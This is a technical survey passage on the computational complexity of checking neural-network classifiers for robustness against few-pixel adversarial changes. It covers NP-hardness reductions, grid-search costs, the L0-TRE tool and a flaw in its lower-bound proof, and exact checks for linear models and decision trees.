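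Some networks have no finite K that holds for all inputs. Luo and colleagues give the example of dot-product attention, the central operation in most language models, whose rate of change grows with the size of its input. This does not rule out a grid check on images, since pixel values stay between 0 and 1 and so keep K finite, but K may be very large.

Finding the smallest valid K is NP-hard in general, though feasible for small networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) does this for networks made of piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. Such a network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function whose Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. The largest of these constants is the network's K. The algorithm repeatedly splits the part of the input space with the highest upper bound, and discards any part whose upper bound is below a constant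 already found elsewhere. This can take exponential time, but stopping early still gives valid upper and lower bounds on K.

A robustness check may not need an exact K. Once a program has divided a box into linear pieces, it can compute the lowest margin on each piece directly, without a grid.

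## Whether the exponential cost belongs to the problem or to the method

The grid-search count of (1 + 1/ε)^n runs applies to only one procedure, so it can't show that the problem itself is hard. Ruan and colleagues state that computing the maximum safe radius is NP-hard, which would rule out fast methods of every kind, but the proof in their appendix "Proof of NP-hardness" contains only this count. The radius is indeed NP-hard to compute, though for a different reason.

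### What a hardness proof has to show

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us answer every question in NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers assume that none exists (P ≠ NP).

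One proves a problem NP-hard with a reduction, which translates each instance of a known NP-hard problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then also solve the old one quickly.

Another paper by Ruan and co-authors attempted a reduction from 3-SAT to the related problem of deciding whether any permitted input leads a network to a permitted output. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the reduction fails because it represents true and false by the signs of numbers. For example, −3 and −1 would both mean "false", but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have opposite signs.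 They repaired a similar proof by another group and showed that the network problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

They also filled a gap in earlier proofs that the question belongs to NP. The input itself might have too many digits to serve as a certificate for a "yes" answer, so a safer certificate lists which ReLUs are active. The network then reduces to linear equations, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. For an L0 check, the certificate would also list the changed inputs, so the question of whether an adversarial example exists at budget t is in NP too.

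### Hitting sets as robustness checks

The hitting set problem asks for the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a given collection. It is a standard NP-hard problem, and it translates directly into an L0 check. Let each element be an input with a value from 0 to 1, and define

g(x) = sum over all sets S of max(0, 1 − Σ x_i for i in S).

The original input is x = 0, where every set contributes 1. The classifier keeps its original label exactly when g is above 1/2. One hidden layer with one ReLU per set computes g, and its weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

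The minimum number of changes needed to alter the label equals the size of the smallest hitting set. If the changed inputs form a hitting set, raising them all to 1 makes every term 0, so g = 0 and the label changes. If they don't, at least one set contains no changed input, so its term is still 1. Then g is at least 1 whatever the values of the other inputs, and the label stays the same.

With the sets {1,2} and {2,3}, for example,

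g = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 1 − x₂ − x₃).

At the original input, g is 2. Raising x₁ or x₃ to 1 removes one term and leaves g at 1. Raising x₂ to 1 removes both terms, so one change is enough and the maximum safe radius is 0. If the set {1,3} is added, the smallest hitting set has two elements and the radius is 1. Intermediate values never reduce the number of changes needed. For example, setting all three inputs to 0.5 also brings g to 0, but it changes three inputs when two are enough.

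A coarse error tolerance therefore doesn't make the problem easier. If the samples include the value 1, as in Wu's thesis, the grid gives the exact radius for these networks even at ε = 1, when each input can take only its original value or one sampled value. The problem at that tolerance is still the hitting set problem, and all of the difficulty lies in choosing which inputs to change.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved a closely related result while studying how hard it is to explain a classifier's decisions. Their "minimum change required" problem is to decide whether flipping at most k of a model's binary inputs can change its output. They proved that this is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) for multilayer perceptrons, which here are fully connected ReLU networks, but solvable in polynomial time for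 some simpler models. They proved hardness by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes of a graph that touch every edge. Vertex cover is the hitting set problem with two elements in each set.

The construction turns the graph into a logical formula with a clause "u or v" for each edge, then builds the formula's gates from ReLUs. "Not" becomes max(0, 1 − x), and "and" adds its r inputs, subtracts r − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The proof covers only inputs of 0 and 1, but the network also works for values in between. The gate for an edge outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v), and the gate that combines all the edges outputs max(0, 1 − g), where g is the sum of max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v) over all edges. The final step changes the answer when this output is at least 1/2, that is, exactly when g is at most 1/2.

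### Exact radii, estimates and budgets

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can compute the maximum safe radius for every ReLU network, even if the method reads the network's weights.

Approximating the smallest number of changes that alters a label is also hard. For the hitting set problem, a greedy method that always picks the element in the most remaining sets uses at most about ln m times as many elements as necessary, where m is the number of sets (ln m is about 7 for 1,000 sets). No polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better factor unless P = NP, and the same limit applies to the smallest number of label-altering changes. Ruan and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds that converge as the search continues, but on some networks the search therefore needs more than polynomial time to bring the bounds within a factor of two, or any other constant, of each other.

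Even if the problem is hard in general, checks at small budgets could still be fast. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in t if some algorithm solves it in f(t) × n^c steps, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but c doesn't depend on t. Barceló and colleagues give the example of vertex cover, which can be solved in about 2^t steps times the size of the graph. The algorithm picks an edge that no chosen node touches, tries each of its two ends, and repeats this at most t times. At t = 5 there are at most 32 combinations to try, however large the graph is.

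The same procedure solves the hitting set problem in about r^t steps if every set has at most r elements. When sets can be of any size, r can be close to n and the advantage disappears. The general problem is W[2]-hard, so it is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, gives a more precise limit. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm solves the hitting set problem in f(t) × n^(o(t)) steps, so the exponent of n must grow in proportion to t. Trying all sets of t inputs takes roughly n^t steps, so a better method can reduce the exponent only by a constant factor.

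These networks also give some support to the claim by Ruan and colleagues that L0 is harder than L1 and L2. The smallest L1 change that brings g down to 1/2 solves a linear program, and the smallest L2 change solves a convex quadratic program. Both programs can be solved in polynomial time. With the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, the smallest L1 change adds 5/12 to each of the three inputs.

But the claim fails for ReLU networks in general. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that "not robust" has a short proof for L1 and L∞, as it does for L0. The L∞ question is also NP-hard, so any L0 check can be translated into an L∞ check in polynomial time. Wurm suspects that norms such as L2 are harder, because the limit on the change is no longer linear. For a ReLU classifier under L2, however, a proof can list the active ReLUs, which again leaves a convex quadratic program,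 so the L2 question belongs to the same class.

### Searching the values inside one box

Once we know which inputs to change, finding their new values is easy in the hitting-set networks but can be hard in others. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether fixing a given set of a network's 0-or-1 inputs determines its output is coNP-complete (NP-complete with "yes" and "no" exchanged). This amounts to checking a single box in which the remaining inputs can vary.

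For ReLU networks, one can search a box exactly without a grid. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that lists all the regions on which the network is linear. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, and these boundaries cut the input space into cells. Within a cell, the inputs to the next layer are linear functions of the network's input, so that layer's neurons cut the cell again with flat boundaries, and each later layer does the same. For each final region, a linear program finds the lowest margin against each of the other labels.

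For a network with n inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and w neurons per layer, the method of Froese and colleagues takes w^((ℓ−1)n) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. They show that it works for any region with flat sides, including a box. In each box of an L0 check, only t inputs vary, and the fixed values of the others can go into the first layer's biases. One box therefore takes about w^((ℓ−1)t) steps, and the check repeats this for each of the C(n,t) boxes.

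With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are at most 101 regions when one input varies, 5,051 when two vary and about 79 million when five vary. These limits don't depend on ε or the Lipschitz constant, so the maximum number of linear programs is the same for a network with very steep slopes as for a nearly flat one of the same size.

Froese and colleagues also prove that this method is close to the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains one node of each colour, all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour. Each node has its own number from a Sidon set, in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum of two connected nodes' numbers identifies their edge. The network's output gains a narrow spike wherever an input equals the number of a node of its colour,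 and another wherever the inputs for two colours add up to the sum for an edge between nodes of those colours.

The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k connected nodes exist, and otherwise stays at least 1 lower. For five colours, it either reaches 15 or stays at or below 14. A fast search for the highest output would therefore find the connected nodes quickly, which is impossible if the hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, for any fixed number of layers, no algorithm can solve the problem in f(d) × N^(o(d)) steps, where N is the size of the network's description.

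This result is for unbounded inputs, but the spikes all lie within a box that can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The result also carries over when the number of changed inputs is limited. Suppose an image has 784 inputs, all originally 0, and five of them represent the colours. The label changes when the output exceeds 14.5, which requires a spike at all five inputs. None of the spikes is at 0, so all five inputs must change. One more neuron can make the label also change when the other 779 inputs all rise to 1. Changing the label then takes at least 5 changes if the connected nodes exist and 779 if they don't, so the maximum safe radius is either 4 or 778.

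Even a very rough estimate of the radius would tell these two cases apart. With more colours and enough spare inputs, the same construction shows that no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to estimate the fewest changes to within a factor of √n, unless P = NP. This limit is much stronger than ln m. It also depends on fine detail in the values, since the node numbers can grow with the cube of the number of nodes while the spikes stay the same width, so a coarse grid would miss most of the spikes.

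Depth also makes the search harder. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers. A layer of a few neurons can fold an interval in half, which doubles the number of linear pieces the later layers produce along it, so thirty such layers can produce about a billion pieces along one line. A budget of one changed pixel therefore doesn't guarantee a fast exact check when the pixel can take any value. With 8-bit values, 256 runs per grey pixel are enough at any depth. Barceló and colleagues found a related effect for networks with 0-or-1 inputs and weights with few digits. Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, the minimum-change query is strictly harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

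At the largest budget, t = n, where the region is the whole input space, no exact check can run in 2^(o(n)) steps if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) translates 3-SAT into this case, with one input per variable and four ReLUs per clause. The network's highest output over the region is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the highest output is m/3, so a check that ran in 2^(o(n)) steps would solve 3-SAT equally fast and contradict the hypothesis.

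The problem itself thus accounts for the exponent in (1 + 1/ε)^n, up to a constant factor, while the base comes from the method. In Soltanalian's networks, the output is always highest at a point where every input is 0 or 1, so 2^n runs are enough and a finer grid is unnecessary. For ReLU networks in general, listing the regions removes ε from the cost.

### Checkers that only run the network

For methods that use only the network's outputs, as grid search does, one can prove lower limits without assuming P ≠ NP.

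Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, which adds up the inputs in a set T of five, subtracts all the others, subtracts 4, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The label changes when the output is above zero. Starting from an image of all zeros, raising the five inputs in T to 1 changes the label. The output can only be positive if every input in T is larger than every input outside it, which can be true of only one set of five, so each run of the network rules out at most one possible T. For 784 inputs, a checker with access only to outputs must make about 2.4 × 10^12 runs before it can return "safe" at a budget of five. Someone who reads the weights can see the answer immediately, because exactly five of them are positive.

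A similar argument applies to the values within a box. Suppose that t inputs vary, the margin is γ at every point tested so far, and the margin changes by at most K × d when no input moves by more than d. Divide each input's range into q equal parts, where q is K/(2γ) rounded down, which splits the box into q^t cells. If the checker has made fewer than q^t runs, some cell has no tested point inside it. The margin could fall at slope K from the edge of that cell to zero or less at its centre without changing any of the results so far, so the checker can't yet answer "safe".

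For K = 10 and γ = 0.2, this means at least 25^t runs. A grid with 26 samples per input is fine enough to prove safety, so grid search needs at most 26^t. With five inputs, the lower limit is about 9.8 million runs and grid search needs about 11.9 million. If K is the only information a checker has about the network, grid search is close to optimal in the worst case.

This is a form of a classical result in Nesterov's 2003 textbook on optimisation. As Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, summarise it, a plain grid search with about (K/δ)^t evaluations is optimal for the hardest functions with Lipschitz constant K, where δ is the required accuracy. They then ask how many evaluations a particular function needs. Finding its lowest value to within δ, and proving it, takes a number of evaluations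 nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (m(x) − m* + δ)^t,

where m(x) is the margin at x, m* is the lowest margin in the box, and the integral runs over the whole box. (They state the result for maxima.) Points where the margin is far above its minimum add little to the total, because a few evaluations can rule out a large area around them.

A constant margin is the worst case. With two inputs and δ = 0.01, the integral is 10,000. If the margin rises from one corner at the same rate as the larger of the two inputs, the integral is about 7. A single evaluation finds the lowest value of a constant function, but proving that no dip lies between the tested points still takes a full grid.

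Bachoc and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It divides the box into cells, evaluates the function at each centre, and uses the Lipschitz constant K to calculate a lower bound on the function in each cell. It then splits the cell with the lowest bound and repeats until the lowest value found is within δ of the lowest bound. Their lower limit assumes that the checker's value for K is larger than the true one, as it usually is for trained networks, and it weakens as the two get closer.

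### Whether the hard cases are contrived

These constructions encode the hitting set problem, which nobody trains a network to solve, and they may depend on exact coincidences between weights that small random errors would destroy. Smoothed analysis is a way to test this. It starts from the worst possible network, adds random noise to every weight, and averages the running time over the noise. The simplex method for linear programming is slow on some contrived problems but fast on average after such noise, which helps to explain why it works well in practice.

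Soltanalian proves that noise doesn't make exact verification tractable in the same way. The proof adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, whose original values lie between −1 and 1. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over this noise for every starting network, a randomised algorithm could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

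The proof uses formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. With 960 clauses, the network's highest output is 320 in the first case and at most 288 in the second, so a threshold of 304 leaves a gap of at least 16 on each side. This gap and the combined effect of the noise both grow with the number of clauses, but the gap is larger. For m clauses, the probability that the noise changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8), or about 10^−52 for 960 clauses.

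If the gap stayed the same size as the network grew, the proof's guarantee would hold only at lower noise levels. In Soltanalian's simulations, the noise level at which the guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011 as the network grew from 1 block to 128, provided the gap grew too, but fell to about 0.0000085 when the gap stayed fixed.

The theorem covers only the full box, but the hitting-set networks are also hard at small budgets, and a small change makes them resistant to the same noise. The change replaces each term of g with max(0, 1/2 − Σ x_i) and lowers the threshold to 1/4. A set with no changed member then contributes 1/2, twice the threshold. If one of its inputs rises to 1, the neuron's input is −1/2 or lower and its output is 0. Noise would have to move a coefficient by hundreds of standard deviations to alter either outcome, so the smallest number of changes is still the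 size of the smallest hitting set, except with negligible probability. This argument needs no special gap between the formulas, because noise in the weights does not affect the count of changed inputs.

None of this shows that trained networks are hard to check. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not rule out fast methods when the input dimension is fixed, when few neurons can switch between active and inactive, or when training produces large margins. In Ruan and colleagues' tests on shrunken digit images, the round of the search that took the least computation examined only single-pixel changes, and it gave an average radius within 7% of the final estimate.

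## What a small limit on changed pixels does to the cost

With a budget of t, a grid search only has to change t inputs, so it never reaches the levels that account for almost all of the worst-case count. As in the full search, level t takes

C(n,t) × Δ^t = Δ^t × n(n − 1)…(n − t + 1) / t! ≤ (nΔ)^t / t!

evaluations. For a fixed t, this is a polynomial in n with exponent t. In the full count, (1 + Δ)^n, the exponent is n itself.

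The table gives the counts for a 784-pixel MNIST image at ε = 0.25 and how long they would take on a computer that runs the network a million times a second.

| Budget (t) | Sets of pixels | Combinations per set | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 4 | 3,136 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2 | 306,936 | 16 | 4.9 million | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 80 million | 64 | 5.1 billion | 85 minutes |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 256 | 4.0 × 10^12 | 46 days |
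| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 1,024 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 79 years |

Going from t to t + 1 changed pixels multiplies the count by Δ(n − t)/(t + 1), which is 1,566 from one pixel to two and 624 from four to five. A computer a thousand times as fast would therefore extend the search by only about one pixel. Even a finished search may not prove an image safe, because by the spacing rule a grid this coarse does so only if the network's output changes slowly.

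The count grows much more slowly with image size than in the full search. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples n, which multiplies the count by about 4 at a budget of one pixel and about 1,000 at a budget of five. In the full search, going from a 14 by 14 image to a 28 by 28 one raises the count from about 10^137 to 10^548. Colour matters more, because each pixel has 64 combinations of samples instead of 4. A 32 by 32 colour image needs 2.1 billion evaluations at a budget of two pixels and 4.7 × 10^13 at three.

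The count is polynomial only if t stays fixed as n grows. To justify studying L0, Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly all of 349 people still recognised images with up to about 5.61% of the pixels changed. That share could be a reasonable budget, and for MNIST it is 44 pixels. Level 44 alone takes about 10^99 evaluations. If the budget stays at 5.61% of the inputs as n grows, the count grows roughly as fast as 1.34^n, which is exponential again, though with a much smaller base than 5^n.

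### How many changes usually alter a label

A search for the maximum safe radius has no preset limit on the number of changed pixels, but it still ends at the first adversarial example. Attacks show that on ordinary classifiers this happens when the number of changed pixels is far smaller than n.

Cinà and colleagues report that their attack needed a median of 16 and 9 changes on two MNIST networks trained to resist attacks, and medians between 11 and 32 on four such CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs and 1,000 labels, the median was 5 for an ordinary network and between 3 and 23 for three robust ones. For colour images, these figures count each changed colour value separately, so the number of changed pixels may be lower.

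These figures are only upper limits, and they depend heavily on the attack. In *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025), three optimisation methods changed about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average for the same network and the same 100 MNIST images.

Images also differ a great deal. Before running their verifier, Deng and colleagues set aside every image with a known adversarial example within the budget. For one MNIST network with 512 neurons, this removed 10 of 100 images at a budget of three pixels and 54 at a budget of six. For another, with 1,000 neurons, it removed 8 and 40 of 99 images.

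Stopping early greatly reduces the number of evaluations, but often not by enough. If the smallest attack on an image takes nine changes, the search must first complete eight levels without finding an attack. Level 8 takes about 2.2 × 10^23 evaluations on an MNIST image, or seven billion years at a million evaluations per second. Plain grid search can therefore find the radius of fragile images but not of moderately robust ones.

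### Why a few changes should be enough

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that in a network with m labels, changing about m inputs is usually enough to turn any label into any other. To support this, they describe an attack that is too slow to be useful but easy to analyse.

The attacker starts with an image x, say of a 7, and picks any image y with the desired label, such as 3. Blending x gradually into y traces a straight line through the input space. A ReLU network divides that space into regions and is linear within each one, so during the blend its m scores follow a path of straight segments from the scores of x to the scores of y.

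The attacker then goes back to x and allows only m of its inputs to change. Near x, an m × m matrix describes how small changes to these inputs affect the m scores. If the matrix is invertible, the attacker can solve m linear equations in m unknowns to find the direction of change that moves the scores along the path. The attacker follows this direction until a ReLU switches on or off or the path turns, then computes the next direction in the same way. At the end of the path, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y, and so the same label.

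This may take thousands of steps, but every step alters the same m inputs, so the L0 distance from x never exceeds m. The argument doesn't hold for L2, where many small changes can add up to a large distance.

The attacker can get stuck at a boundary where a ReLU switches if the solution on each side points back towards the other. Changing one more input gives a line of solutions instead of a single one, so the attacker can pick a solution on the far side of the boundary. The attacker then changes m + 1 inputs in total, or 11 for the ten digits.

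Shamir and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs and 95.72% accuracy. By changing only the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. Many of their 1,000 randomised runs failed partway, but some completed the path. With 10 pixels, they found no adversarial examples.

Having many inputs helps the attacker. Suppose twenty flat boundaries divide the input space into about a million regions, and the region determines the label. If the attacker changes one input by enough, the signs of that input's twenty weights determine which side of each boundary the point ends up on. There are 2^20, or about a million, sign patterns, so reaching any given region this way takes about a million inputs. With two inputs, the attacker can also choose the ratio between the changes, which gives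 each pair 40 patterns. In tests with random weights, the 31,125 pairs from 250 inputs covered about 35% of all patterns, and the share rose rapidly towards 100% with more inputs. A larger n therefore increases the computation at every level of a grid search, but it may also let the search stop at a lower level.

### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption for an L0 check is that inputs can take any value, however large or negative. Shamir and colleagues state that, because of this assumption, their analysis doesn't apply directly to images. The toy classifier from earlier outputs "bright" when its three inputs add up to more than 0.5. If the inputs are (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), changing the first to −0.4 lowers the sum to 0.4, so one change flips the label. If values must stay between 0 and 1, flipping the label takes two changes. Shamir and colleagues suggest that an attacker could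 stay within the range by changing more inputs by smaller amounts, but they leave open how many more inputs this would take. They mention an earlier result by other researchers that stays within the range but needs a number of changes proportional to √n.

The matrices must also be invertible. Shamir and colleagues argue that a random matrix of real numbers is singular (not invertible) with probability zero. But the matrices in a ReLU network are not random in this sense. If only nine neurons in some layer are active, the ten scores can respond to the inputs in at most nine independent ways, so the 10 × 10 matrix is singular whatever the weights are.

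The hitting-set networks from the previous section are a counterexample to the argument. A network built from fifty sets with no elements in common has only two labels, but changing its label requires changing fifty inputs, one from each set. This is true even if inputs can take any value, because once an input has switched off its set's neuron, raising it further has no effect on the output.

Even with invertible matrices, the attacker's steps might keep getting shorter and converge on a point partway along the path. Shamir and colleagues avoided this in their tests by adding randomness, but they could not prove that it never happens. They also describe a worst case in which every input has to change because one region requires all inputs to be below 1 and the other requires them all to be above 2.

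The prediction of m + 1 changes assumes an attacker who wants a particular label and reproduces all m scores exactly. An L0 check only tests whether the label can change at all, which often takes far fewer changes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the prediction is about 1,001 changes, but Cinà and colleagues found medians between 3 and 23. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the median was 32, well above the predicted 11, perhaps because pixel values are limited or because the attack missed smaller solutions. The argument explains why radii tend to be far below n, but finding the radius for a particular image still requires a search.

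### Bounding the radius from both sides

Ruan and colleagues released a tool, L0-TRE, that computes lower and upper bounds on the radius after every level of the search, so a user can stop at any time and still have a useful result. They renamed it DeepTRE in the conference version of their paper.

At level t, the tool first estimates the sensitivity of every set of t inputs, meaning how far the original label's confidence can fall when only those inputs change. It runs the network on the Δ^t samples for each set, with all sets and all test images in one batch, and takes the lowest confidence for each set.

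For twenty MNIST images at t = 1, the batch holds 62,720 altered images, but memory use grows quickly with t. At four bytes per pixel, the 4.9 million altered copies of a single image at t = 2 take up about 15 gigabytes, and the copies at t = 3 take up 16 terabytes. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, like the one Ruan and colleagues used, has to process the higher levels in parts.

For the lower bound, the tool ranks the sets by sensitivity and checks the sample that caused the largest fall. If the network gives this sample a different label, the tool sets the radius to t − 1 and stops processing the image. Otherwise it raises the lower bound to t.

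To find the upper bound, the tool applies the most damaging change for the most sensitive set of inputs, then adds the change for the second most sensitive set, and so on until the label changes. The number of inputs changed by then is enough for an attack. The tool evaluates all of these combinations in one further batch.

Some of the accumulated changes may be unnecessary, so the last step, called tightening, tries to undo as many as possible while keeping the input misclassified. Ruan and colleagues treat this as a smaller version of the original search and reuse the same code. The tool then moves on to level t + 1.

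For the toy classifier, the tool again starts from (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), with samples at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and uses the sum of the inputs as the confidence in "bright". Setting one input to 0.125 lowers the sum by 0.775, 0.475 or 0.075. The largest fall leaves a sum of 0.925, which is still "bright", so the lower bound on the radius is 1. Adding the second-largest fall brings the sum to 0.45 and changes the label, so the radius is exactly 1. The tool finds this after the 12 evaluations of level 1 and at most three more, while a plain search would have to enter level 2, which has 48 evaluations.

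The shortcut works here because each input has the same effect whatever the others do, but it can fail badly when inputs interact. Suppose the label changes only when two particular pixels are both white. Neither has any effect alone, so at t = 1 both rank at the bottom of the list, and the tool may change hundreds of other pixels before it reaches them. At t = 2, the tool tests the pair directly.

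### The 2018 experiments

Ruan and colleagues used a laptop to test the tool on two MNIST networks. They ran 5,300 images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels up to t = 3, and 2,400 full-size images up to t = 2. The number of evaluations helps explain these limits, since t = 3 takes 79 million for a shrunken image and 5.1 billion for a full-size one.

The estimate of an image's radius is the midpoint between the two bounds. For the shrunken images, the average estimate was 1.97 at t = 1 and 2.1 at the end. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image because it needs only 784 evaluations to measure sensitivity. For most images on both networks, the bounds met or nearly met within the levels tested.

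The first round can be inaccurate for individual images, despite the small difference between 1.97 and 2.1. For the hard image mentioned earlier, level 1 gave a lower bound of 1 and an attack with 27 changes, so the midpoint was 14. Level 2 narrowed the gap to 1, and the midpoint fell to about 2.5, while the average over all images hardly moved. Ruan and colleagues say the "uncertainty radius" fell from 26 to 1, but 26 is the whole gap between the bounds. By their own definition, the radius is half the gap, or 13.

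The final average of 2.1 is also an estimate, because the search stopped at t = 3 even on images where the bounds had not met. For those images, the true radius could lie anywhere between the bounds.

The upper bounds are useful as attacks. On CIFAR-10, level 1 alone produced adversarial examples with an average of 2.62 changed pixels, fewer than any other attack in the comparison. On MNIST, the tool was 18 times as fast as one established attack and 100 times as fast as another. These comparisons used attacks from 2018 or earlier and networks that were not specially trained to resist attacks.

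Ruan and colleagues also ran level 1 on five large ImageNet networks, using one photograph. For AlexNet, an early eight-layer network, the bounds met because no single change that the tool tried altered the label, but two changes did. For the sixteen-layer VGG-16, they report a robustness of 15. The lower bound after level 1 can't exceed 1, so this figure depends almost entirely on how good the attack was.

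### A label change that the test can miss

The lower bound depends on one label check per level, at the sample where the original label's confidence is lowest. With two labels, this check is enough because the confidences add up to 1. That sample therefore has the highest confidence in the other label, so if any sample changes the label, this one does.

With three or more labels, the check can pass even though another sample on the same grid changes the label. The tool then raises the lower bound to t, although it has already evaluated an adversarial example with at most t changes.

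The error is in the proof of Theorem 3, which states that the lower bounds guarantee safety. Ruan and colleagues suppose that an adversarial example exists within the bound. They correctly show that the most sensitive set lowers the original label's confidence at least as much as this example does. They then conclude that the most sensitive set must also change the label. This doesn't follow, because the original label can still have the highest confidence if the rest is split among several other labels.

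The same step appears in the paper's proof that the upper bounds never rise from one level to the next. It does less harm there, since a program can keep the smallest adversarial example it has found so far. A lower bound that is too high is more serious, because it means declaring an input safe when it isn't.

The check is still reliable when the lowest confidence is above 1/2, because no other label can then be ahead at any sample. It is also reliable when the lowest confidence is below 1/m, where m is the number of labels, because some other label must then be ahead at the sample the tool checks. For ten digits, if the lowest confidence is between 0.1 and 0.5, an unchanged label at the checked sample does not rule out a different label at another sample.

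The repair, as described earlier, is to search for the lowest margin instead. Deng and colleagues, whose verifier settles most of their test images at five changed pixels without a grid, define the check in this way. An image is safe if

min over j ≠ y of min over x of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) > 0,

where y is the original label, f_j is the score for label j, and x ranges over every input within the budget. For ten digits, a verifier can treat this as nine separate problems, one for each wrong label. A grid search can handle all nine at once by subtracting the highest other score at each sample. It should also rank the sets by their lowest margin when it builds the upper bound, since a set that lowers the original label's confidence without helping any one rival may do little to change the label.

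## Exact checks that need no grid

A program that can read a model's parameters can check robustness exactly without trying values on a grid. For linear classifiers and some tree models, it can compute the exact maximum safe radius in a fraction of a second. It can also avoid the grid for neural networks, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its margin has the form

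margin = b + w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n.

Changing input i affects only the term w_i·x_i. If the weight is positive, the most damaging value is 0, which lowers the margin by w_i·x_i. If the weight is negative, the most damaging value is 1, which lowers the margin by |w_i|·(1 − x_i). To find the smallest number of changes that alters the label, a program sorts these reductions and adds them, largest first, until their total reaches the margin.

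For example, take five inputs and b = 2, which gives a margin of 2.5:

| Input | Weight | Original value | Most damaging value | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |

Changing inputs 5 and 1 leaves a margin of 0.3, and changing input 3 as well brings it to −0.6. Three changes therefore alter the label, and the maximum safe radius is 2. Input 2 has the second-largest weight, but changing it lowers the margin the least because its value is already close to 1.

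When at most t inputs change, the lowest possible margin is exactly the original margin minus the t largest falls, where an input's fall is the most it can lower the margin on its own. The inputs' separate effects add up, so the total drop can't exceed the sum of those t falls, and setting those t inputs to their most damaging values reaches that sum.

A grid search at ε = 0.25 would return the wrong radius for this example. With samples from 0.125 to 0.875, three changes lower the margin by at most 2.225, so the search would find no adversarial example in its first 820 evaluations. It would then find one with four changes and return a radius of 3.

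Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps, or several thousand for an MNIST image. With ten labels, the program repeats the procedure for each of the nine wrong labels. For colour images, it adds up the falls for each pixel's three colour values and sorts the pixels by their totals.

Barceló and colleagues use the same argument to show that their minimum-change problem takes polynomial time for perceptrons, which are linear classifiers with a yes-or-no output. The inputs are 0 or 1, so flipping an input lowers the score by its weight, with the sign reversed if the input is 0. The problem is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers, where the effect of one input depends on the others.

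The sort also shows why some linear models are fragile. If a few inputs have very large falls, changing only those inputs is enough to flip the prediction. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) compares two linear models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, both with a test error of 1.5%. The model whose training concentrated the weight on a few pixels was much easier to fool.

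### Decision trees and one-split trees

A decision tree compares one input feature with a threshold at each branching point and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. The comparisons on the way to a leaf limit each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach that leaf fill a box.

A program finds how many inputs must change to reach a leaf by counting those whose original values lie outside the leaf's intervals. The lowest count among the leaves with a different label is the smallest number of changes that alters the answer. No attack can succeed with fewer changes, since it must end in one of those leaves and change every input that lies outside that leaf's intervals.

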